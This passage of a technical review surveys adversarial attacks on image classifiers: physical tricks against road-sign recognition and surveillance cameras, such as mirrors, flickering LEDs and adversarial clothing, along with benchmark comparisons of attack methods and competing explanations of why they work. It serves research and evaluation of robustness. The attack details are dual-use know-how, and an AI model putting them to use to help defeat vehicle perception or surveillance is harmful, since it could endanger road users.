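Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, review attacks that use light and shadow instead of printed images. In one experiment, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read the sign as 80 km/h. The GhostStripe attack uses flickering LEDs to create stripes that appear in the camera's image but that people looking at the sign can't see. Other researchers made reflective patches that affect sign-recognition systems only when headlights shine on the patches at night.

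Gupta and Passerone consider the camera and other sensor inputs the most exposed part of a self-driving car's vision system because an attacker needs only cheap objects and no access to the model. This is compatible with the results of Wang and colleagues, since an attack can be easy to attempt and still usually fail. Gupta and Passerone also warn that studies in this area use different datasets, models, attackers and measures, which makes their success rates hard to compare.

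### Practical obstacles

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, studied whether a military opponent could hide vehicles with adversarial patches. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues put printed patches on a Jeep and on the ground along its route, and filmed the Jeep from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They designed the patches with full access to the three detectors they targeted, and made them robust to changes of scale.

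When Zhang and colleagues added the patches digitally, detection rates fell to nearly zero. The printed patches also disrupted detection at low altitude, but they stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. The researchers estimate that at real military surveillance distances, a patch might have to be at least the size of a football field, which is too large for a moving vehicle.

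Video makes hiding harder still. Even if a patch worked on 99% of frames, the detector would correctly identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an opponent would often do better with cheaper methods of hiding that don't target AI.

The argument from distance is weaker for road signs, because a car comes close to every sign it passes. The study also left out decoys, which wouldn't need to fool the detector in every frame to set off false alarms.

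### Use outside research

Clothing is the best-documented use of these attacks outside research. At the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, the designer Kate Rose introduced a clothing line with patterns meant to confuse licence plate readers. The line was also for sale online, according to Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion*. By August 2026, many companies were making adversarial clothing, according to Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026). In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) reports seeing a shirt by Simon Weckert work in a demonstration.

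Sales and demonstrations don't show how often the clothes work in ordinary use, and careful physical tests are rare even in research. According to Biometric Update, researchers from Microsoft, Harvard and elsewhere found that real-world testing was minimal and often an afterthought in the biometrics papers they examined.

The noRecognition project, which the security specialist Bill Swearingen presented at Def Con in August 2026, involved far more testing, but nearly all of it was digital. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports 31.7 million tests in search of patterns that work on 11 models at once. Swearingen had beaten every model individually, but a pattern that beat one often failed on others. The project sells small runs of shirts and neck gaiters, and keeps its strongest patterns offline so that camera operators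 can't train their models on them.

*DarkCogswell* (hamradio.my, 2026) reports that, in simulation, patterns covering a whole garment hid the wearer from a detector taken from commercial cameras in 148 of 240 tests (61.7%). The project compares its patterns with plain black garments of the same size, since covering the body can also defeat a detector. Real fabric folds and stretches as people walk, and distant cameras lose the pattern's fine detail. *Project noRecognition* (Paganini, 2026) calls the results promising but reports significant gaps between simulation and real-world use.

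In the project's first public physical test, Swearingen and the car-video company Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of the patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock, a surveillance company. Swearingen said the test proved the pattern was effective, but a single drive can't establish a success rate. According to TechSpot, the pattern is meant to defeat only the recognition software and doesn't stop the camera from recording, so a person watching the video could still see the car.

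## Why there are so many methods and how they compare

Attacks differ partly because they solve different problems. The pattern on the printed turtle that Inception v3 classified as a rifle had to work from many angles, while the changes to the image file of the pig that ResNet-50 classified as a wombat had to be tiny. Attacks also differ because researchers have found better ways to solve the same problem.

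The table describes ten attacks by the choices that define them. The size column gives the measure of the change to the image and whether the attacker has a fixed budget or looks for the smallest change that causes misidentification. The objective is the quantity that the attack raises or lowers.

| Method | Goal | Size of change | Knowledge | Objective | Search | Computing cost | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
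| FGSM | Usually any wrong class | L∞, fixed | Full | Cross-entropy | One step | 1 gradient | File |
| PGD | Either | L∞ or L2, fixed | Full | Usually cross-entropy | Repeated steps from a random start | Tens or hundreds of gradients | File |
| DeepFool | Any wrong class | L2, smallest | Full | Margin | Steps to the nearest boundary | A few rounds | File |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | Either | L2, smallest | Full | Logit margin plus distance | Adam, with a search for c | Up to 200,000 gradients | File |
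| JSMA | Chosen class | L0, smallest | Full | Target logit against the rest | Best pair of pixels each time | One Jacobian per pair | File |
| Universal perturbation | Any wrong class | L∞ or L2, fixed | Full | Share of labels changed | DeepFool over many pictures | High once, then almost nothing | File |
| Square Attack | Usually any wrong class | L∞ or L2, fixed | Scores | Margin | Random squares | Thousands of queries | File |
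| Boundary Attack | Either | L2, smallest | Label only | Distance from the original | Random walk along the boundary | Very many queries | File |
| VISTA-Proxy | Chosen content | L∞, fixed | None of the target model | Likeness to a second picture | Changes guided by eight surrogates | No queries to the target | File |
| Expectation over transformation | Chosen class | Penalty on visible difference | Full | Average over many views | PGD on simulated views | Many views per step | File or object |

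### Different problems and better searches

Attack methods differ both in the problem they solve, which is defined by the goal, the measure of perturbation size, the attacker's knowledge and the form of delivery, and in the objective, search and amount of computation they use to solve it. JSMA and PGD solve different problems, because JSMA changes a few pixels completely and PGD changes all of them slightly, so comparing their success rates doesn't show which is better. The Carlini–Wagner attack had no limit on the size of the perturbation, so its 100% success rate doesn't show that it beats PGD either.

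Fixed-budget and smallest-change attacks can provide much the same information, so the choice between them matters less. The distances from a smallest-change attack also give the robust accuracy at any budget, and an attacker can run PGD at several budgets to estimate the smallest one that works.

Comparing attacks with different knowledge is informative only when the attack with less knowledge wins. Square Attack sees only the classifier's scores, so an attacker who also has the parameters could have found any picture it finds. If it beats a gradient attack on the same network and budget, the gradient attack has searched badly. Croce and Hein saw this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Square Attack left fewer digits correctly classified than any of three gradient attacks on eight of nine networks, and it tied with the best of them on the ninth.

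When two attacks share the whole problem, the one that finds more mistakes is simply better. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, ran FGSM and 20 steps of PGD on one MNIST network with the same L∞ budgets. The table gives the network's accuracy:

| Budget | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% |
| 0.20 | 27.9% | 6.0% |
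| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% |

PGD's advantage is 28 points at a budget of 0.15 and almost nothing at 0.02 or 0.30. At 0.02 neither attack can do much, and at 0.30 almost any attack succeeds. Someone who tested only those two budgets would have concluded that the methods were about equal. The settings may also have limited PGD at the largest budget, because each step moved a value by 0.01 and 20 steps could therefore move it by only 0.2.

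### How comparisons go wrong

The number of attack steps can change which network looks more robust. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pretrained image networks with an L2 budget of 0.25. A picture survived if the correct class still scored higher than the original runner-up. For ViT-B/16, 60.1% of pictures survived 10 steps of PGD, but only 8.4% survived 200. DINO ViT-S/16 lost 2.0 points over the same increase in steps. Across the 42 networks, the 10-step survival rate had a rank correlation of −0.006 with the later loss, so it did not predict which networks would lose most.

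Running 200 steps on everything raised the computing time on a graphics processor from 2.15 to 41.03 hours. Huang and colleagues found a better warning sign in the same 10-step test, which they call drift. Suppose the gradient predicts that the best single step will cut the correct class's lead by 1 logit, but the step cuts it by 0.8 and 10 steps of PGD cut it by 1.5. The drift is the difference between the two actual cuts, 0.7, divided by the predicted 1. A large drift means that the search was still gaining a lot after its first step, so a longer search will probably gain more. Median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss. Seventeen networks lost at least 20 points. With time to retest only 11 networks, choosing by drift would have found 11 of the 17, and choosing by survival rate would have found 5.

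More steps don't guarantee a stronger attack. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with each of seven fixed step sizes, and the loss tended to level off at a lower value than a better search reached. To compare attacks fairly, researchers therefore have to give each one the same total computation, including restarts, and check that it has stopped improving.

Papers can use the same name for different versions of a standard test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used AutoAttack without one of its components and with 40 steps instead of 100. The resulting accuracies were about 0.5% higher than those on the public leaderboard RobustBench. This difference doesn't affect comparisons within the paper, because every model was tested the same way, but it could change the result of a close comparison with a model on the leaderboard.

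### AttackBench

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared gradient attacks under one set of rules. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original researchers' code, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries per picture, with each forward or backward pass counting as one query. For fixed-budget attacks, the benchmark searched for the smallest budget that worked. It also kept the closest adversarial example each attack found, even when the attack itself would have returned a worse one.

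Their measure, optimality, compares an attack with the best known result:

optimality = (a·ε₀ − A) / (a·ε₀ − A*)

Here a is the accuracy on unaltered pictures, and A is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against the budget. A* is the same area for an imaginary attack that uses, for each picture, the closest adversarial example found by any attack in the benchmark. Both areas stop at ε₀, the budget at which the imaginary attack leaves no picture correctly classified.

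If four pictures are all correctly classified at first, and their closest known adversarial examples are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, then ε₀ is 4 and A* is the average distance, 2.5. An attack that finds distances of 1, 3, 3 and 5 has an area of 2.75, because the 5 counts as 4. Its optimality is (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5), or 83%. An attack that found examples at twice the closest known distances would score 33%.

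On CIFAR-10, the best average scores were 98.4% under L0 (σ-zero), 93.2% under L1, 92.9% under L2 and 97.6% under L∞ (a targeted version of APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD). FGSM scored 62.9% under L∞, even with a search for its best budget. DeepFool scored only 40.6% under L2, but it ran 13 times as fast as the leading attack with about a quarter of the queries, so it might still suit someone who needs a rough distance for a million pictures.

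The winning attacks all normalised the gradient or used a similar technique, so the length of a step didn't depend on the gradient's size. They also all changed the step size during the run.

#### The same attack in different software

Some of the largest gaps were between implementations of the same attack. Under the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26%. The toolbox restarted the attack five times by default, while the original code ran it once. The restarts used up the 2,000 allowed queries before the program could try smaller perturbation budgets.

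On ImageNet, the original code did worse, scoring 39.1% under L∞ compared with 97% for the version in the AdvLib library. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used cross-entropy, while AdvLib used a different loss. They also found five programming errors, some of which crashed the attack.

Most of these gaps come from default settings, which Cinà and colleagues largely did not change. A low score may therefore result from poor defaults rather than a poor method. A paper that reports beating "APGD" needs to specify the program, its version, the loss and the number of restarts.

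### AutoAttack

No attack in AttackBench matched the best known result on every picture, which is a reason to combine several. The usual combination is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed as a minimum test for any new defence, with no settings to tune. It has four components:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, aiming at any wrong class, for 100 steps.
2. APGD with a loss called DLR, aiming in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, for 100 steps each.
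3. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest change, aiming at nine classes for 100 steps each.
4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

#### Auto-PGD

APGD, short for Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε. Each move combines three-quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search returns to the best picture so far. The steps start long to explore the permitted region and get shorter to refine the best result.

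On 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks, APGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32.

#### The DLR loss

DLR stands for difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − z_r) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, z_r is that of its strongest rival, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. With logits of 4, 2 and 1, and the first class correct, DLR is −2/3. A defence that multiplied all the logits by 100 would make the cross-entropy gradient vanish but leave DLR at −2/3. The targeted version replaces z_r with the target's logit and z₃ with the average of the third- and fourth-highest.

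#### Components that fail differently

Croce and Hein chose attacks with different weaknesses. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss can vanish, and FAB needs usable gradients of the logits. Square Attack uses no gradients, but it usually finds fewer mistakes than gradient-based attacks when the gradients are good. The table shows robust accuracy for five defences, each named after the researchers who proposed it. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

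| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Chan, CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

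FAB failed on every image for Xiao's network, where Square Attack was the strongest component. On Atzmon's network, cross-entropy found almost no adversarial images. DLR was the most dependable across all the defences tested. It was never more than 12 points behind the best component, while cross-entropy was as much as 89 points behind.

AutoAttack counts a picture as broken if any component succeeds. A picture contributes to robust accuracy only if no perturbation within the budget changes the answer, so one successful perturbation is enough to rule it out, whichever component found it. A failed attack is inconclusive because a better search might succeed, so averaging the components' results would mix proof with inconclusive results. The last column can be lower than every other figure in its row because the components break different pictures. On the Wang and Zhang network, they broke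 2.2% more of the pictures together than the best did alone.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 networks, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them.

#### Where the standard version doesn't apply

Some classifiers use random numbers and can give different answers to the same picture. For these, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step and leave out FAB, because the pictures it produces lie so close to the decision boundary that a slight random change can make the attack fail. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, tested a randomised network with the version of AutoAttack meant for such models. They treat scores from the standard version only as context, since the two tests are not equivalent.

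A fixed set of attacks also can't account for every defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist that includes diverse attacks, a check that they have converged, and adaptive attacks, which are built against the particular defence. AutoAttack helps with the first two, but someone still has to design the adaptive attack.

### Ensembles of smallest-change attacks

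Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combined AttackBench's optimality measure with AutoAttack's rule that any success counts. They began with seven smallest-change attacks, including their own adaptation of APGD, and added targeted runs and restarts. A program built an ensemble for each measure of size. At every round it gave more queries to whichever attack raised the average optimality most per extra query, until it reached a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per picture. The researchers used 17 networks to build the ensembles and 13 others to test them.

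The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 test networks. The second column covers the whole range of budgets, and the last two cover only the standard budget.

| Measure | Optimality at least as high | Robust accuracy at least as low | Average difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
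| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack thus remains slightly stronger under L∞ at the budget most researchers use, and it averaged at most 6,691 queries per picture there. The L2 result is better evidence for the new ensembles. With 4,000 queries, the ensemble already matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks, and AutoAttack used more queries than that on seven of them. The optimality comparison is rougher because AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines.

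A full curve matters because the ranking of two networks can reverse as the budget grows. In one study, varying the L2 budget moved 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. The Defense Optimality Index, proposed in the same study, instead ranks defences by the area under the whole curve. This removes the need to choose a budget, but it can hide that one network is better against small changes and another against large ones.

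Curves can also save computation. Extra queries can only lower a network's measured robustness, so if a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000, there is no need to continue testing the new one. But the ensembles contain only gradient attacks with full access to the network, so a defence that makes the gradients less useful to an attacker could still look stronger than it is.

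### Criticism of attack-based scores

In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) object to equating robustness with accuracy under a particular attack. Such a score depends on the chosen attack, measure and budget, and it usually requires labelled test pictures and a lot of computation. For example, AutoAttack took 5.4 hours to test one large network on 1,000 pictures.

One proposed robustness score requires no attack. A program calculates one input gradient for each of ten unlabelled public photographs, marks the edges in each photograph and in a map of the gradient's signs, and measures how well the two sets of edges match. The idea is that a robust network's sensitivity follows the shapes in the picture, while a fragile network's is scattered. Scoring 14 networks took about 18 seconds. Across eight tests, the score put pairs of models in the same order as a 50-step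 PGD attack 83.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For models that answer questions about pictures, the figure was 73%.

Durgule's *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) had already given a reason to be cautious about inferring robustness from gradients. In PGD attacks on small networks trained on pictures of clothing, the average loss curves and the similarity between successive gradients looked much alike in networks with substantially different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the first mistake separated the networks better, but measuring it requires an attack. The experiment was small and didn't test the edge-matching score, so it doesn't refute the later proposal.

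The proposal's own evidence provides a stronger reply. Wang and colleagues needed attacks to check whether their score worked, and they recommend using it to decide which models to test first, not to replace attacks. Attack-based rankings were also less arbitrary than the criticism suggests. On the 14 networks, PGD and AutoAttack ordered 96.7% of pairs the same way, despite using different budgets.

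One of seven models that link pictures with text ranked first for robustness when tested with PGD but usually fifth by the edge-matching score, and this disagreement is unresolved. If a stronger attack made the model misidentify many more pictures, that would show that PGD had overstated the model's robustness. If stronger attacks also failed, the edge-matching score would look less reliable, though the model could still have undiscovered weaknesses.

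## Why small changes fool image classifiers

A change too small for a person to notice can switch a classifier from 99% confidence in one class to 99% confidence in another. Researchers know how to make such changes but disagree about why they work. Proposed explanations include the way a network adds up its inputs, the patterns in its training images, the geometry of the space of possible images, and the way a network packs many features into few neurons.

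### The linear account

Szegedy and colleagues first suggested that adversarial examples lie in pockets that are rare but densely scattered among possible pictures, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simpler explanation with two premises. A picture has very many input values, and networks respond almost linearly to small changes in them because designers choose near-linear parts that are easy to train.

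Take a classifier that multiplies each of n input values by a weight of size w, positive or negative, and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every value by ε in its harmful direction, the effects add up to

εwn

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, most of the effects cancel out, and their total is typically about

εw√n

The aligned changes therefore shift the margin √n times as much as the random ones typically do. That factor is about 388 for a picture with 150,528 input values, but only 2.4 for six pixels. A random pattern that typically shifts the margin by 0.01 would shift it by 3.9 if every change had the right sign. Unequal weights reduce the factor a little, to about 310 if the weights follow a bell curve.

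Goodfellow and colleagues tested the second premise by moving a handwritten digit steadily along the direction of their one-step attack. The logits changed along nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers filled one long stretch of the path, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of scattered pockets. They also compared a deep network's mistakes with those of two simpler classifiers, looking at altered digits that both the deep network and the simpler classifier got wrong. On these digits, a linear classifier gave the same wrong answer as the deep network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to stored patterns. This suggests that attacks transfer partly because different networks learn similar linear weights. But 54.3% is still far above the 11% expected from picking a wrong digit at random, so the comparison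 doesn't isolate the effect of linearity very well.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that a larger picture increases the original score as well as the attacker's effect on it. If both grow in proportion to the number of pixels, the larger picture gives the attacker no advantage. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200 and trained a linear classifier on each size. At both sizes, they needed a root-mean-square change of roughly 0.16 per pixel to make the classifier misidentify 99% of the digits.

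A linear classifier has no adversarial examples on one constructed problem, in which the left half of every picture is random noise and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives every pixel in the right half equal weight. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would also find that picture ambiguous.

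Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, correct the original arithmetic but keep its conclusion. Networks usually start training with weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√n, which stops the logits from growing with the size of the picture. The aligned effect is then proportional to

ε · n · (1/√n) = ε√n

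so it grows more slowly than Goodfellow and colleagues thought, but it still grows while the logits stay the same size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this for many standard designs before training.

Researchers tested whether larger pictures make trained networks easier to attack by enlarging CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels wide to up to 256, copying neighbouring pixels to fill the space. The extra pixels contain no new information, and networks trained on each size were equally accurate. But the sum of the absolute gradients still grew in proportion to the square root of the number of pixels, and the networks trained on larger pictures were easier to attack.

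Regularisation, which constrains a model during training, may explain why the two enlargement experiments seem to conflict. Tanay and Griffin regularised their classifier more than was best for its accuracy. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues regularised their networks strongly, by training them on attacked pictures, the effect of picture size disappeared. Near-linear behaviour and many inputs therefore make a classifier easy to attack unless its training prevents this.

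### The useful-features account

The linear account doesn't explain why training gives weight to patterns that people can't see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that training does this because those patterns help predict the right label.

They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

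the average of y · f(x) is above zero

and robustly useful if the same is true after the attacker has done their worst:

the average of min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) is above zero

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose a classifier can take two independent measurements of a picture. The first averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and using it alone misclassifies 16% of animals. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and using it alone misclassifies fewer than one in a million. If both follow bell curves, the most accurate classifier gives the second measurement 250 times the weight of the first. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.2 barely affects the first but makes the second almost always wrong. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on unaltered pictures, so it does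 not discourage reliance on the second measurement.

#### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real perturbations contain useful features:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training picture, choose another class as the target.
3. Use PGD to make a small change that gets the classifier to answer with the target class.
4. Label the altered picture with the target class, so that a picture that still looks like a dog might have the label "cat".
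5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these pictures alone.
6. Test it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

One version used randomly chosen targets, while in the other every class's target was the next class in the list. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test pictures. The second column is for a simplified version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
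|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10% and 11%. The training labels look wrong to a person, so anything the new classifiers learned about real cats must have come from the perturbations.

The version with fixed targets has lower scores but gives stronger evidence. With random targets, a perturbation might add a faint trace of a visible cat feature that could help the new classifier. With fixed targets, relying on visible features would hurt the classifier, because one that learned "dog shapes mean cat" would get ordinary dogs wrong. The new classifier still reached 43.7% accuracy.

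In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features from the data. They started with a network made more robust by adversarial training, which uses attacked pictures. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they chose another picture at random and altered it until the robust network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these altered pictures was 85.4% accurate on normal test pictures and 48.2% accurate under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.25. A network trained in the same way on the original pictures was 95.3% accurate on normal test pictures and 4.5% accurate under the attack. Changing only the data therefore made the network much more robust, though far less so than adversarial training, which gave 82.5% accuracy under the same attack.

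#### Transfer between networks

If the data contain useful but fragile features, separately trained networks should learn many of the same ones, so an attack on one network should often work on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those pictures were also the ones that, after ordinary training, were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is what the explanation predicts, though five designs is a small sample.

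#### Replies

In one of several published replies to Ilyas and colleagues' paper, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks, and found that a classifier trained on them doesn't learn to recognise ordinary pictures. Such examples exploit quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, and claim only that useful, non-robust features are enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

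Gabriel Goh measured how much visible information leaks into the pictures with random targets and found that this leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy. Goh also showed that the definition covers a less interesting kind of feature, made by combining a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues reply that a classifier could not have learned anything from their relabelled pictures if the perturbations had exploited only features of that kind.

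More recent support comes from a privacy paper, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, which describes training that reverses adversarial training and pushes a face classifier towards non-robust features. With a ResNet-152, attempts to reconstruct recognisable faces from the network succeeded 6.5% of the time, down from 84%. The method protected privacy better and kept accuracy higher than rival defences, but it made the network easier to fool with adversarial examples. The results show that a classifier can identify faces well using features that give an attacker little to reconstruct. This is indirect evidence that such features are plentiful, because the experiment measured reconstruction and not what people can see.

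### Geometric accounts

#### A tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin's explanation starts from the fact that real pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pictures. Training has to place the decision boundary correctly among real pictures, but the boundary can lie at almost any angle in directions where real pictures don't vary.

Suppose each picture has two values, a and b. The value of a is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and b is always 0. A classifier that uses the sign of a makes no mistakes, and every picture is 1 unit from its boundary. A classifier that uses the sign of a + 10b gives the same answers, because b is always 0. But every picture is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, units from this second boundary, and an attacker can cross it mostly by changing b.

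The pictures can vary slightly along this direction. Tanay and Griffin calculate that tilting a boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the answers when the pictures' variance along the tilt direction is a millionth of their variance in the other direction. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) demonstrates the effect on handwritten 3s and 7s. The tilted classifiers performed as well as the original on unaltered digits but became steadily easier to fool.

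These results show that a boundary can tilt without harming accuracy, but they do not show that ordinary training tilts it. Tanay and Griffin found that training did tilt the boundary for a type of linear classifier when regularisation was weak. As an explanation of deep networks, tilting conflicts with the relabelling experiment. In the two-value example, b is useless for classifying real pictures, so a classifier trained on changes to b would learn nothing useful. But the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on perturbations learned to classify real pictures.

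#### Proofs that some vulnerability is unavoidable

Other researchers have proved that, for certain kinds of data, no classifier can resist small changes. Many of these proofs rely on a property of high-dimensional spaces, which a sphere illustrates. Suppose the pictures are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 150,528 dimensions, and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. The fewest pictures are close to an error when the errors all lie together in a round cap. Each coordinate of a random point on this sphere has a standard deviation of 1/388. Along the axis through the middle of the cap, the cap's edge is therefore about 2.3/388 from the sphere's centre, and 99% of all points are no further than 2.3/388 from the centre on the opposite side. Nearly every picture is therefore within about 4.7/388, or 0.012, of an error, however the errors are arranged.

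This conclusion follows only if pictures are spread out in this way. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that the proofs by Gilmer and colleagues and by Shafahi and colleagues assume data spread over spheres or throughout the whole space, and that real pictures are spread in neither way. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and they do so more closely in photographs with more pixels. Ilyas and colleagues add that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard sets of pictures, which one would not expect from such a barrier alone. There may still be some limit for real pictures, but these proofs don't establish how large it is.

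### Features that share neurons

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that small changes fool classifiers because of superposition, in which a layer of the network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction, or a pattern of activity across the neurons. A layer with 20 neurons can have only 20 directions at right angles to each other, so if it represents 100 features, some of their directions must overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others.

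This usually does little harm, because an ordinary picture activates only a few features and the network learns to ignore weak signals. An attacker can activate many features slightly at once. If the attacker raises feature i by aᵢ, and its direction overlaps with the target's by cᵢ, the target feature rises by

Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ

If 100 features each overlap by 0.1 and each rises by 0.05, each contributes only 0.005, but the total is 0.5. The small contributions add up as in the linear account, but here they come from features that share neurons.

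Gorton and Lewis first tested this on small networks that compress 100 numbers into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them. These networks use more superposition when fewer of the numbers are active at a time, so the researchers could control the amount. Across 30 networks, more superposition generally meant greater vulnerability, except for a dip in vulnerability where the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, so in these small networks superposition and vulnerability affect each other.

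Nobody can control or directly measure superposition in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis looked for indirect evidence in ResNet-18. They used sparse autoencoders, which are programs trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. The programs rebuilt the activity of robust networks more accurately, which suggests that these networks have less superposition. PGD pictures also activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary pictures in the last group of layers (351 compared with 126). Both results fit the superposition explanation, but robust networks may be easier to rebuild for other reasons, and any unusual picture might activate extra features. Even in the small networks, robust versions often resisted attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

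### Observations that tell the accounts apart

Several well-known facts don't help to choose between the explanations. Every explanation allows carefully aligned changes to have far more effect than random ones. Robust networks are usually less accurate on ordinary pictures, but this would be expected whether they have given up useful features or have less superposition and so room for fewer features. The observations in the table are more informative.

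| Observation | Fits | Difficult for |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations alone can teach a network to classify real pictures | Useful features, superposition | Tilting along directions in which real pictures don't vary |
| Copying pixels makes pictures easier to attack | Linear account | Barriers that depend only on the data |
| Training can make networks much more robust | Linear account with regularisation, useful features, tilting, superposition | Proofs of unavoidable vulnerability, if applied to real pictures |
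| Some adversarial examples neither transfer nor teach anything | Tilting, superposition | Useful features as the only cause |

Superposition is in the first row because, according to Gorton and Lewis, a perturbation activates mixtures of features that are useful in themselves. Transfer is harder to explain by superposition, since separately trained networks would have to pack their features together in similar ways.

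The linear account is also incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues note that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust, and that some adversarial examples depend on the classifier being nonlinear near the input. Even so, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of a CIFAR-10 network's gradients almost determined its vulnerability to very small changes, across several training methods.

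Several of the explanations can be true together because they concern different steps. Near-linear arithmetic lets small effects add up, classifiers learn to rely on fragile patterns in the data because those patterns are useful, and superposition may create more ways to attack. The relabelling experiment is the best evidence that the data matter. Nobody can yet test the role of superposition by changing its amount in a real classifier and measuring the effect on robustness.

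### Comparison with people

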